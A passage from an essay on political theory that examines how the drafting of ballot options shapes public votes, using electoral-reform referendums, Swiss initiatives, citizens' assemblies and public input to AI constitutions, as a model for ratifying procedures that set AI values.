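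The philosopher Gerald Gaus defended supermajorities for ordinary legislation because he thought wrongly coercing people is worse than wrongly failing to pass a law. Ganghof (2012), in *Does Public Reason Require Supermajoritarian Democracy?*, replies that people can reject unjustified coercion without agreeing that voting rules should favour the status quo. People disagree about what counts as coercion, and the effort of passing a law and people's attachment to what they already have may protect the status quo enough. Ganghof starts from equality, so anyone who wants to depart from majority rule has to justify doing so. He adds that if everyone prefers every proposed law to having no law, there is no oppressive law to guard against.

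If a failed vote only delays the decision, irreversibility strengthens Gaus's side of the argument, because the public can reconsider a good procedure it rejected but may never be able to undo a bad one it adopted. This asymmetry disappears if a failed vote lets a developer permanently impose its own values. A higher threshold would then make it easier for the developer to do so, which would strengthen the case for simple majority rule.

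Distrust of voters is another common reason for a higher threshold. Hédoin (2024), in *Public reason, democracy, and the ideal two-tier social choice model of politics*, argues that the choice of voting rule must consider how likely people are to base their votes on judgments they could not justify to everyone else. He thinks a democracy must either accept such votes or adopt a more "elitist" rule that treats some political judgments as inferior. In a ratification vote, an elitist rule would require the drafter to decide which present values deserve less influence, which is part of the judgment that idealization is supposed to improve.

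The remaining reply is to adopt a procedure only if several counting rules agree on it. Officials can check this before anything irreversible happens, and if every reasonable rule elects the same procedure, it doesn't matter which rule they use. In the running example, plurality, instant-runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze elect A, while Borda and anti-plurality elect B. The rules disagree, but none of them elects C or D, so officials could narrow the menu to A and B and hold a majority vote, which A would win.

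Counting how many rules support each procedure would be less reliable, because ranked pairs and Schulze are near-clones. Requiring all the rules to agree would also let the drafter block a procedure by adding one more rule to the list. Nobody in the three blocs ranks B last, so anti-plurality elects B however large each bloc is. If anti-plurality were on the list, the public could not adopt A even if A's bloc grew to 90%.

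## Referendums on electoral systems

Voters in several places have chosen the rule for electing their own legislature, which is the closest any public has come to voting on a decision procedure. In most of these votes, the existing system was *first past the post*, which is plurality voting within each district. One common alternative was instant-runoff voting, also called the alternative vote, preferential voting or ranked voting. Most of the others were proportional. Under *mixed-member proportional* representation (MMP), people vote for a local member and a party, and parties get extra seats until their share of parliament roughly matches their share of the party vote. Under the *single transferable vote* (STV), people rank candidates in districts that elect several members.

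| Vote | Choice | Needed for change | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand 1992 | Keep or change; which of four alternatives | Advisory | 55% | 84.7% for change, 70.5% for MMP |
| New Zealand 1993 | First past the post or MMP | Majority | 85% | 53.9% for MMP |
| New Zealand 2011 | Keep MMP or change; which of four alternatives | Majority, then a second vote | 74% | 57.8% for keeping MMP |
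| United Kingdom 2011 | Alternative vote, yes or no | Majority | 42% | 67.9% no |
| British Columbia 2005 | STV, yes or no | 60%, and majorities in 60% of districts | 61% | 57.7% yes |
| British Columbia 2009 | First past the post or STV | Same as 2005 | 55% | 60.9% for first past the post |
| British Columbia 2018 | First past the post or proportional; ranking of three proportional systems | Majority | 42% | 61.3% for first past the post |
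| Prince Edward Island 2016 | Ranking of five systems | Advisory | 36% | 52.4% for MMP after transfers |
| Prince Edward Island 2019 | MMP, yes or no | Majorities in 60% of districts | 76% | 51.7% no |
| Yukon 2025 | Ranked voting, yes or no | Majority, advisory | 53% | 56.2% yes |

### Two rounds in New Zealand

In 1978 and 1981 New Zealand's Labour Party won more votes than the National Party but fewer seats. A royal commission recommended MMP in 1986. In a non-binding referendum in 1992, voters said whether they wanted a change and, whatever their answer, chose one of four alternatives: MMP, STV, preferential voting and a *supplementary member* system, which adds some proportional seats without correcting the imbalance in the local ones. A year later, voters would choose between the winner and first past the post in a binding referendum.

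The choice of rivals for MMP probably did not change the result. MMP won 70.5% of the vote, so it would have beaten any of them head to head. Even if the drafters had added a second version of MMP and the two versions had split that vote evenly, each would have received about twice STV's 17.4%.

The second round was much closer. A little over a million people voted for change in 1992, and about the same number voted for MMP in 1993, but votes for the old system rose from under 200,000 to about 885,000. The 1993 vote coincided with a general election, which brought in many people who had skipped the first round. Most of them seem to have preferred the old system, though the totals cannot show how individuals moved between rounds. A drafter who had made the 1992 vote final could have claimed a 70% mandate for a system that only 54% supported when nearly everyone voted.

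New Zealand used MMP from 1996 and reviewed it by referendum in 2011, again with two questions. This time MMP was the existing system, and a majority voted to keep it. First past the post led the second question, on alternatives, with 46.7% of valid answers, but about a third of voters left that question blank or filled it in wrongly. Because of the majority for MMP, a different list of alternatives could not have changed the result.

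### One alternative in the United Kingdom

The British referendum of 2011 resulted from a coalition agreement. The Conservatives wanted to keep first past the post and the Liberal Democrats wanted the single transferable vote, so they offered voters the alternative vote, which was neither party's first choice. Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, had called the alternative vote "a miserable little compromise" in 2010. MPs rejected an amendment that would have let voters choose a proportional system.

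Excluding proportional systems guaranteed that none could win. It is much less certain whether one would have won if offered, since the public never voted on one, and some supporters of proportional representation may have voted no because they saw the alternative vote as a poor substitute. But small changes to the question are very unlikely to have reversed the result, because 18% of voters would have had to switch sides.

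The Conservatives also differed from the school boards in Romer and Rosenthal's model, which wanted their proposals to pass. A drafter who prefers the fallback has no reason to seek the most popular alternative and some reason to offer a weak one.

### British Columbia's assembly and its threshold

British Columbia's government gave the drafting to a *citizens' assembly* in 2004. Officials chose 160 members at random, a man and a woman from each of the 79 electoral districts and two Indigenous members. The members spent most of a year learning about electoral systems, holding public hearings and deliberating. They preferred STV to MMP by 123 votes to 31, and then recommended it to the public by 146 to 7. Voters could therefore accept or reject STV, but not choose MMP.

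The government still set the threshold, which was 60% of the overall vote. In 2005, STV won 57.7% and had majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, so the province would have adopted it under simple majority rule.

The government held a second vote in 2009 instead, and support fell to 39.1%. The new ballot named both systems rather than asking for a yes or no. Similar wording changes shifted polls by a few points before Britain's EU referendum, but support here fell by more than 18. The government also now paid for campaigns on both sides, and more time had passed since the 2001 election, when one party won all but two of the seats. Both ballots mentioned that the assembly had proposed STV, so naming the assembly was not enough to keep voters' support.

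Support for MMP in New Zealand grew after people had used it, so it may be wrong to conclude that the 60% rule saved British Columbia from a system most people did not want. If the province had adopted STV in 2005, voters in 2009 would have been judging a system they knew.

In 2018 the provincial government drafted the options itself and required only a majority. On the first question, voters chose between first past the post and proportional representation in general. On the second, they could rank three proportional systems. MMP won the second question, but this had no effect because first past the post won the first. Grouping the three systems may have lost the reformers votes, because someone who liked MMP but feared one of the others could not safely support change. One of the three, dual-member proportional, had never been used anywhere. But more than 11% of voters would have had to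 switch to change the result, and the grouping alone seems unlikely to have put off so many.

### Prince Edward Island's ranked ballot

A legislative committee in Prince Edward Island put five systems on one ranked ballot in 2016. Officials counted it by instant runoff.

| System | First choices | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| First past the post | 31.2% | 42.8% |
| Mixed-member proportional | 29.0% | 52.4% |
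| Dual-member proportional | 21.5% | – |
| Preferential voting | 10.6% | – |
| First past the post with seats for party leaders | 7.6% | – |

The remaining 4.7% of ballots ranked neither finalist. If the province had counted only voters' first choices, as it did in its ordinary elections, first past the post would have won. Plurality would then have selected itself, in the sense of the previous section. Instant-runoff voting did not select itself, since it came fourth under the name "preferential voting". People might have voted differently if they could mark only one system, and supporters of the two main proportional systems would have had good reason to unite behind one of them. Still, among these referendums, this is the clearest case in which the counting rule probably determined the outcome.

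MMP won Prince Edward Island's 2016 plebiscite, but the government did not enact it. The premier, Wade MacLauchlan, questioned whether a vote with 36% turnout was a clear enough mandate. A new vote in 2019 dropped the other three alternatives to the existing system and coincided with a provincial election. Turnout more than doubled, and MMP lost narrowly. As in New Zealand, reform did better when fewer people voted. The government could choose both the date and the options, and the date may have mattered more.

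### A shortlist of flags

New Zealand's votes on its flag show in unusual detail how a menu of options is drafted. Party leaders nominated candidates for a panel, which received 10,292 designs from the public in 2015. The panel cut these to 40 and then to four. Three showed a fern leaf, and two of those were the same design by Kyle Lockwood in different colours. The fourth was a koru, a spiral based on an unfurling fern frond. After a petition and a social media campaign, Parliament added a fifth design, Red Peak, which was not based on a fern.

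New Zealand voters ranked the five flag designs in late 2015. Lockwood's red, white and blue version led on first choices by 41.6% to 40.2% and would have won a plurality count, but his black, white and blue version won the final count by 50.6% to 49.4%. Splitting votes between these two similar designs did not let a rival win, because together they had 82% of first choices and Red Peak had only 8.8%.

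Adding Red Peak gave voters another option but almost certainly did not change the winner. If we remove it from every ballot, each voter's ranking of the two Lockwood designs stays the same, and those two would still have reached the final round. The winner could have been different only if Red Peak drew in people who would otherwise not have voted.

In March 2016, New Zealanders voted by 56.7% to 43.3% to keep their existing flag rather than adopt the alternative they had chosen earlier. They had chosen that alternative before anyone asked them whether they wanted a new flag, the reverse of the order in 1992, so people who wanted no change could help pick a weak design. A more popular design among the thousands that the panel rejected might also have done better. But it would have needed to win over nearly 7% of voters from the existing flag, which most people had preferred in polls since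 the 1970s.

### Votes from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, voters in seven US states rejected proposals for nonpartisan primaries, ranked-choice voting or both. According to OPB's *Ballot measures to upend state election systems failed across the country* (2024), most of the measures combined the two, so a voter who liked only one had to accept both or neither. Lack of money does not seem to have been the problem, since ABC News' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US* put the reformers' campaign at more than $100 million. Nevada voters had approved a similar measure in 2022, which would have changed the state's system if constitutional amendments there did not need approval at two consecutive elections. They rejected it in the second vote.

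Alaska narrowly adopted both reforms in 2020, and opponents have since tried twice to repeal them. They lost by 743 votes out of more than 320,000 in 2024, according to the certified result in Ballotpedia's *Alaska Repeal Top Four Ranked Choice Voting Initiative (2024)*. They lost by a wider margin in November 2026, when 53.5% voted against repeal, according to unofficial figures in Percival's *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (2026). The 2026 measure would also have ended some rules on disclosing political donors, as KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026) explains, so it is unclear from the result how many people voted to keep ranked ballots and how many voted to keep the disclosure rules. Massachusetts voters rejected a top-two primary the same year, according to WXXI News' *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked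 choice voting, top-four primaries* (2026).

The Sightline Institute, which favours these reforms, suggests that Alaska may have been an exception in 2024 because its voters already knew the system. It also helped that a "no" vote kept ranked voting in Alaska but rejected it elsewhere. Yet when the system was unfamiliar and "yes" meant change, Alaskans had adopted it by almost as thin a margin as they kept it in 2024. The system may have had more supporters in Alaska from the start.

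In Yukon, a Canadian territory, a citizens' assembly of 38 people recommended ranked voting in 2024. It could propose at most one alternative, as Elections Yukon's *Plebiscite* explains, so nobody could vote for a proportional system. The assembly suggested asking people whether they supported "the adoption of a Ranked Vote system replacing the current system". According to Fort Frances Times' *The big question*, government staff wrote a longer question that named both systems, and the cabinet approved it. "Yes" meant change in both versions, and no published test compares them.

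Yukon voters chose to change their electoral system in November 2025, by 10,186 of 18,130 votes in the unofficial count reported by CKOM (2025). The Yukon Party, which won the election held the same day, had promised to respect a clear wish for change. Its leader, Currie Dixon, then called the process flawed and the question poorly considered, according to CJME. In April 2026, members of the assembly were still asking him to act on the result, and he still opposed the change, CKRW (2026) reported. British Columbia's reform failed in 2005 because its 57.7% support was below the province's threshold, while Yukon's 56.2% was above its threshold but did not oblige anyone to act.

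### What voters knew and whom they trusted

Most people find electoral systems dull, and many voters looked for a way to decide without studying the details. Fred Cutler and colleagues (2008) studied surveys of British Columbians from the 2005 referendum campaign and found that people who knew about the citizens' assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Knowing that ordinary citizens had written the proposal could make up for knowing little about the single transferable vote (STV).

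Ontario held a similar assembly, which recommended MMP, but 63% of voters rejected the proposal in 2007. Peter MacLeod, a specialist in public participation, says in *Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly* (2025) that familiarity with the assembly was more strongly linked to voting yes than knowledge of the electoral system was. He thinks Ontarians identified with their assembly less than British Columbians did with theirs. The link with familiarity doesn't prove that the endorsement changed votes, since people already interested in reform were probably more likely to have heard of the assembly.

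Parties can provide the shortcut instead. Paul Whiteley and colleagues (2012) surveyed voters in the British referendum and found that feelings about party leaders and opinions about the alternative vote itself both helped predict how people voted. The Conservative prime minister campaigned against the change, Clegg campaigned for it, and Labour was divided. Clegg had become unpopular by then, so his support may have hurt the reform more than it helped.

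Accurate official explanations can also sway voters. Elections Yukon illustrated the two systems with an invented election in which the candidate who led on first choices lost after transfers. This example makes the difference easy to see, but Elections Yukon itself noted that only about 11% of first-round leaders lost in Australia's 2022 elections. An example in which both systems elected the same candidate would have been more typical and made the reform look less important. Someone explaining procedures A and B would face the same choice of example, but with no record of how often the two disagree.

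### How idealization procedures differ

People choosing an electoral system can look at places that already use it. New Zealanders could study MMP in Germany, and Elections Yukon told voters that Australia and Papua New Guinea used ranked voting. An unfamiliar system would still produce a legislature, which voters roughly understand. No country has run any of the four idealization procedures, and voters might not recognise the results. They would therefore depend more on endorsements and on the drafter's examples than people did in these referendums.

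Electoral reforms are also easy to revisit. New Zealand voted on MMP again after five elections under it, and Alaskans have voted on their system three times in six years. Before Yukon's assembly met, a committee of the territory's legislature recommended holding one vote before any change and another after a trial period. A trial of procedure D would be very hard to arrange because the procedure might leave nobody able to end it.

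Voters in these referendums mostly favoured the existing system. Ten US state measures to adopt ranked-choice voting averaged 45.7% in favour and 54.3% against, according to Ballotpedia's *Ranked choice voting on the ballot*. These results don't justify expecting the same caution in a ratification vote. People who voted no in British Columbia were choosing a kind of election they had taken part in all their lives. If the fallback in a ratification vote were an AI with values its developer had chosen, people who voted no would be taking a chance on something as unfamiliar as any of the proposals on the ballot.

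## Open nomination, rival drafts and citizen-drafted menus

New Zealanders could vote for the Red Peak flag only because Parliament gave way to a petition. A stronger right would let people put an option on the ballot without anyone's permission. A reform of the menu disperses drafting power if people who disagree with the drafter can put their own text before voters, but it only moves that power if they have to persuade someone else, who then decides what voters see.

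### Open nomination

Under open nomination, any proposal with enough signatures goes on the menu. The maximum length of the menu depends on how many signatures a proposal needs and how many proposals each person may sign. If a proposal needs signatures from 5% of the public and each person may sign only one, at most 20 proposals can qualify. If each person may sign seven, the maximum is 140. Without a limit on signing, any number can qualify.

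Canada has required only 100 signatures to nominate a parliamentary candidate and let voters sign for as many candidates as they liked. Campaigners for electoral reform used these rules in a 2025 by-election in Alberta, helping to bring the number of candidates to 214. Elections Canada dropped the printed list of candidates and had voters write in a name. A drafter could similarly flood a menu of idealization procedures with dozens of versions of B. Clone-resistant counting would limit the effect on the result, but few voters would read all the versions. A high signature threshold would prevent the flooding, but it favours groups that can pay people to collect signatures.

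Chile tried a middle course when an elected convention wrote a new constitution in 2021 and 2022. The public could submit proposals, and the convention had to debate any that gathered 15,000 signatures. Each person could sign as many as seven. Of about 2,500 published proposals, 78 qualified. The convention could still leave these out of the draft that went to voters, and it rejected the one with the most signatures, which would have protected individual pension savings.

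Proposed idealization procedures would also need a technical check to exclude slogans that can't be implemented. If the developer ran the check, it could reject any procedure it disliked by calling it unworkable. An independent body could run it instead, but its staff would probably need the developer's help to understand the system.

### Options that change the result without winning

The sponsors of an option can sometimes gain by withdrawing it. Suppose petitioners nominate A, B and C but not D. A wins under plurality, Borda, instant-runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze. The 31% of voters who rank B first prefer C to A, so they gain if B's sponsors withdraw it, because C then beats A by 60% to 40%.

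Under almost any counting rule, a losing option can sometimes change the result by withdrawing. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) studied rules that elect any option all voters rank first and that use only voters' rankings of the options on the ballot. They proved that, with three or more potential options, if a losing option can never change the result by withdrawing, the rule must be a dictatorship.

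Many rules don't choose as though they followed a single group ranking, so the proof can't apply Arrow's theorem to them directly. Dutta and his co-authors therefore start with cases in which all voters put the same three options on top, and show that a rule meeting both conditions must follow a group ranking there. By Arrow's theorem, each of these cases has a dictator. They then show that the same voter is the dictator in all of these cases and in every other case.

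Under the theorem, trouble must arise for some set of rankings, but that set may be rare. If a rule always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, a losing option's withdrawal can change the result only when a cycle or a tie leaves no Condorcet winner.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton's 1998 draft includes an example by Jeffrey Banks with the same three rankings as the running example, but with different letters and one voter per ranking. As shown earlier, strategic voters elect D if B is missing and the winner between A and D meets C. Banks's example shows why B might be missing. If B entered last, strategic voters would elect A, which B's supporters like least, so those supporters keep B off the ballot and accept D.

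This works only if C's sponsors prefer D to A, since otherwise they would withdraw C and let A win. A drafter who wants D can meet this condition by nominating C as well. The 40% who like A best could still defeat the plan by nominating B themselves. A rule that only genuine supporters may nominate an option would remove this protection, though it looks like a sensible defence against flooding.

### Rival drafts in Switzerland

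Swiss citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can put a constitutional amendment, called an initiative, to a national vote. Parliament can reject the initiative on a few legal grounds but cannot rewrite it, though it can put its own counter-proposal on the same ballot. Voters say whether they accept each draft, then answer a *deciding question* about which should take effect if both pass.

Until 1987, Swiss voters could not vote yes to both an initiative and its counter-proposal. Suppose 60% of voters want a change, with 32% preferring the initiative and 28% the counter-proposal. If they can approve only one, both drafts fail. Swissvotes, an archive of Swiss referendums, records the complaint that the ban favoured the status quo for this reason. If voters can approve both, each draft gets 60%, and a deciding question determines which one is adopted. The 40% who want no change may also answer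 that question. If they all find the counter-proposal less bad, the counter-proposal wins by 68% to 32%, even though more of the people who want a change prefer the initiative.

The ban dated from 1891. According to the Ständerat's *Initiatives populaires. Procédure de vote* (1985), a record of debate in the upper house, the lower house had voted for it by 47 to 30 with nearly half its members absent. In 1987, 63.3% of voters chose to end it.

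In March 2026 the Swiss voted on an initiative to protect the supply of cash and on a counter-proposal. The results from the town of Sierre, in Ville de Sierre's *Votations fédérales* (2026), show why the third question matters.

| Question in Sierre | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the initiative? | 3,003 yes, 1,817 no | 62.3% yes |
| Accept the counter-proposal? | 2,965 yes, 1,649 no | 64.3% yes |
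| Which, if both pass? | 2,411 initiative, 2,173 counter-proposal | 52.6% initiative |

The counter-proposal had the higher share of yes votes, but the initiative won the deciding question. At least 1,088 of the 4,880 people who voted must have said yes to both. Nationally, the initiative failed with 45.6% yes and the counter-proposal passed with 73.4%, according to the polling institute gfs.bern, so the deciding question had no effect.

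In Swiss national votes, voters and cantons may prefer different drafts. Officials then add each draft's share of voters to its share of cantons, according to the government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal* (2026). An initiative preferred by 54% of voters and 40% of cantons would score 94 and lose to a counter-proposal with 106.

The Swiss method disperses drafting power, since the petitioners' own text reaches the voters. But parliament writes its counter-proposal second, which is a large advantage when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and most people would accept any of the three over the fallback. Parliament can answer an initiative for A with C, one for B with A, and one for C with B, and win the deciding question every time. Requiring both sides to submit sealed drafts on the same day would remove this advantage.

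A second draft can also be nearly the same as the first. Bluewin's *What the cash referendum is about* described the differences between the two cash proposals as "not immediately apparent". Both required the national bank to guarantee the supply of cash, but only the initiative required a vote before any change of currency. A counter-proposal like this may be an honest compromise or a way to keep the popular part of an initiative and drop the part that parliament dislikes.

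Two drafts are few for a question like idealization. Liechtenstein uses the same method for several competing initiatives, according to its government's *The "double yes"*. But if voters approve three or more drafts, a single question about which they prefer may produce no majority, and the choice of counting rule matters again.

### Citizens as drafters

Drawing drafters by lot keeps parties and developers from choosing them, but it doesn't settle who sets the assembly's task, picks its experts or writes the final text. British Columbia's assembly could choose among electoral systems, while Yukon's could propose only one alternative.

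A citizens' assembly's proposal can change a lot before the public votes on it, as happened in Ireland. In 2021 an assembly recommended replacing the constitution's words about a woman's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government drafted a weaker text under which the state would "strive" to support care within families, and 73.9% of voters rejected it in March 2024. Voters might also have rejected the assembly's wording, which was not on the ballot.

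An assembly on idealization would depend heavily on its experts, many of whom would work or have worked for AI companies. Sponsors of rival procedures could each choose some of the experts, which would at least keep one organizer from choosing them all.

Iceland and Chile asked people outside parliament to write a whole constitution. Iceland began with a forum of about 950 people, most of them chosen at random, who discussed what the constitution should protect, but neither country chose its drafters at random.

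| | Iceland | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | 25 people, elected and then appointed by parliament | 155 elected members |
| Draft finished | July 2011 | July 2022 |
| Public vote | About two-thirds in favour, 49% turnout | 61.9% against, 86% turnout |
| Force of the vote | Advisory | Binding |
| Afterwards | Parliament did not adopt the draft | The old constitution stayed |

Iceland's drafters posted their work online as they wrote and took comments from the public. The ballot then asked whether the draft should be the basis for a new constitution, along with five more questions about its contents, so voters could support the draft and still disagree with part of it. A majority wanted the constitution to provide for a national church, which the draft did not. Chileans, by contrast, had to accept or reject all 388 articles of their draft together, and voting was compulsory.

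Iceland's draft failed because parliament had the final say and did not act on it. In Chile, the voters rejected the draft. 78% of them had asked for a new constitution in 2020, but most then voted against the convention's draft, and in 2023 they rejected another written by a more conservative council. Chile therefore kept the constitution its voters had asked to replace. The same could happen with a menu of idealization procedures if most people disliked the fallback but could not agree on a replacement.

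### Public input at AI companies

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked Americans to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles used to train a language model. In 2025 OpenAI asked people in 19 countries about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains who did what in the first project, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) does the same for the second.

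| Step | Anthropic's project | OpenAI's project |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people |
| Starting material | 21 statements, written or adapted by the researchers | Prompts chosen by OpenAI, with four AI-written responses to each |
| What participants did | Voted on statements and could add their own | Ranked responses, gave reasons and wrote scoring criteria |
| Who turned this into text | Researchers | A researcher or an AI model |
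| What decided the outcome | A consensus score, with a cut-off set by the researchers | OpenAI's internal review |

Anthropic's project was much closer to open nomination. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ones they judged irrelevant. The statements they cut included "The AI should report illegal activity", which they thought no change to the constitution could achieve. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded the results into 75 principles.

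The published lists show that at least nine of Huang and colleagues' 21 starting statements survived in the final constitution, alone or merged with similar ones, and five of the nine came from principles Anthropic already used. They nevertheless think the starting statements made little difference, because participants added so many more. Participants might have proposed the same ideas anyway, since most people oppose torture and racism.

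The consensus score had a larger effect. The researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement. If 90% of both groups agree, the score is 0.81. If 95% of one and 60% of the other agree, it is 0.57, below the cut-off of about 0.72. A statement could therefore fail with the support of more than three-quarters of participants, which counts against the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule.

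A consensus filter protects minorities by leaving out whatever people disagree about. The statements that failed included one that an AI should put the common good first and another that it should put individual liberty first. People might divide in much the same way over whether to extrapolate values individually or together. The filter could then remove A, B and C from the menu, and the developer would decide.

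The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers did not measure how closely either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet measured this for particular principles. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on disability rights.

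OpenAI consulted participants but kept more control, including over the drafting. Participants' rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the existing Model Spec. Where the rankings differed, a researcher or an AI model proposed changes, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI says that changes to higher-level rules were less likely to pass, and that it did not check the final proposals with participants.

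### When a language model writes the options

A language model can turn thousands of comments into a short menu. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and co-authors presented a way to do this with a guarantee. Suppose 100 people write down their views and the menu has room for five statements. The model looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. The method assigns those 20 to that statement, sets them aside and repeats the search with the remaining people.

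If the model searches and predicts ratings perfectly, no 20 people can rightly complain that the menu lacks a statement they would all rate at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below that level. In a test about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants said the menu represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

A perfect version applied to idealization procedures would never choose D while B was available, because any group would rate B higher. It would also give each large bloc something it liked. Both protections depend on the model generating B and correctly predicting what people would say about it.

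The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and co-authors at Google DeepMind described in 2024, produces a single statement instead of a menu. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted several group statements, another predicted how each person would rank them, and the Schulze voting rule picked a winner from the predicted rankings. Participants criticized the leading statement and the machine revised it. They preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

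Searching for common ground suits a group that needs a joint statement better than it suits a ratification vote. Voters need to see where the procedures differ, and a popular compromise between A and C might hide those differences.

In both methods people supply the opinions, but the model writes every option and discards most before anyone sees them. Whoever trains and instructs the model therefore gains much of the drafter's power. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2026 workshop raised a similar worry about AI interviewers. An interviewer influences the result when it decides what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers.

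Team Mirai, a Japanese party with seats in both houses of parliament, uses a chatbot to question citizens about problems and draft proposals. As a safeguard, the party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it is right. This catches mistakes about one person's views, but the citizen cannot tell whether a later step leaves their summary out. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the party avoids taking a position on divisive issues and puts them to a direct vote.

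Organizers could also run the same comments through models from several companies and publish every draft. The drafts might still all miss the same things, since the companies train their models on similar data, and somebody would have to choose among them. A right of petition would be a better check. If citizens who gathered enough signatures could add a text that every model had left out, the companies would no longer control what reached the ballot, though their drafts would still have the advantage of coming first.
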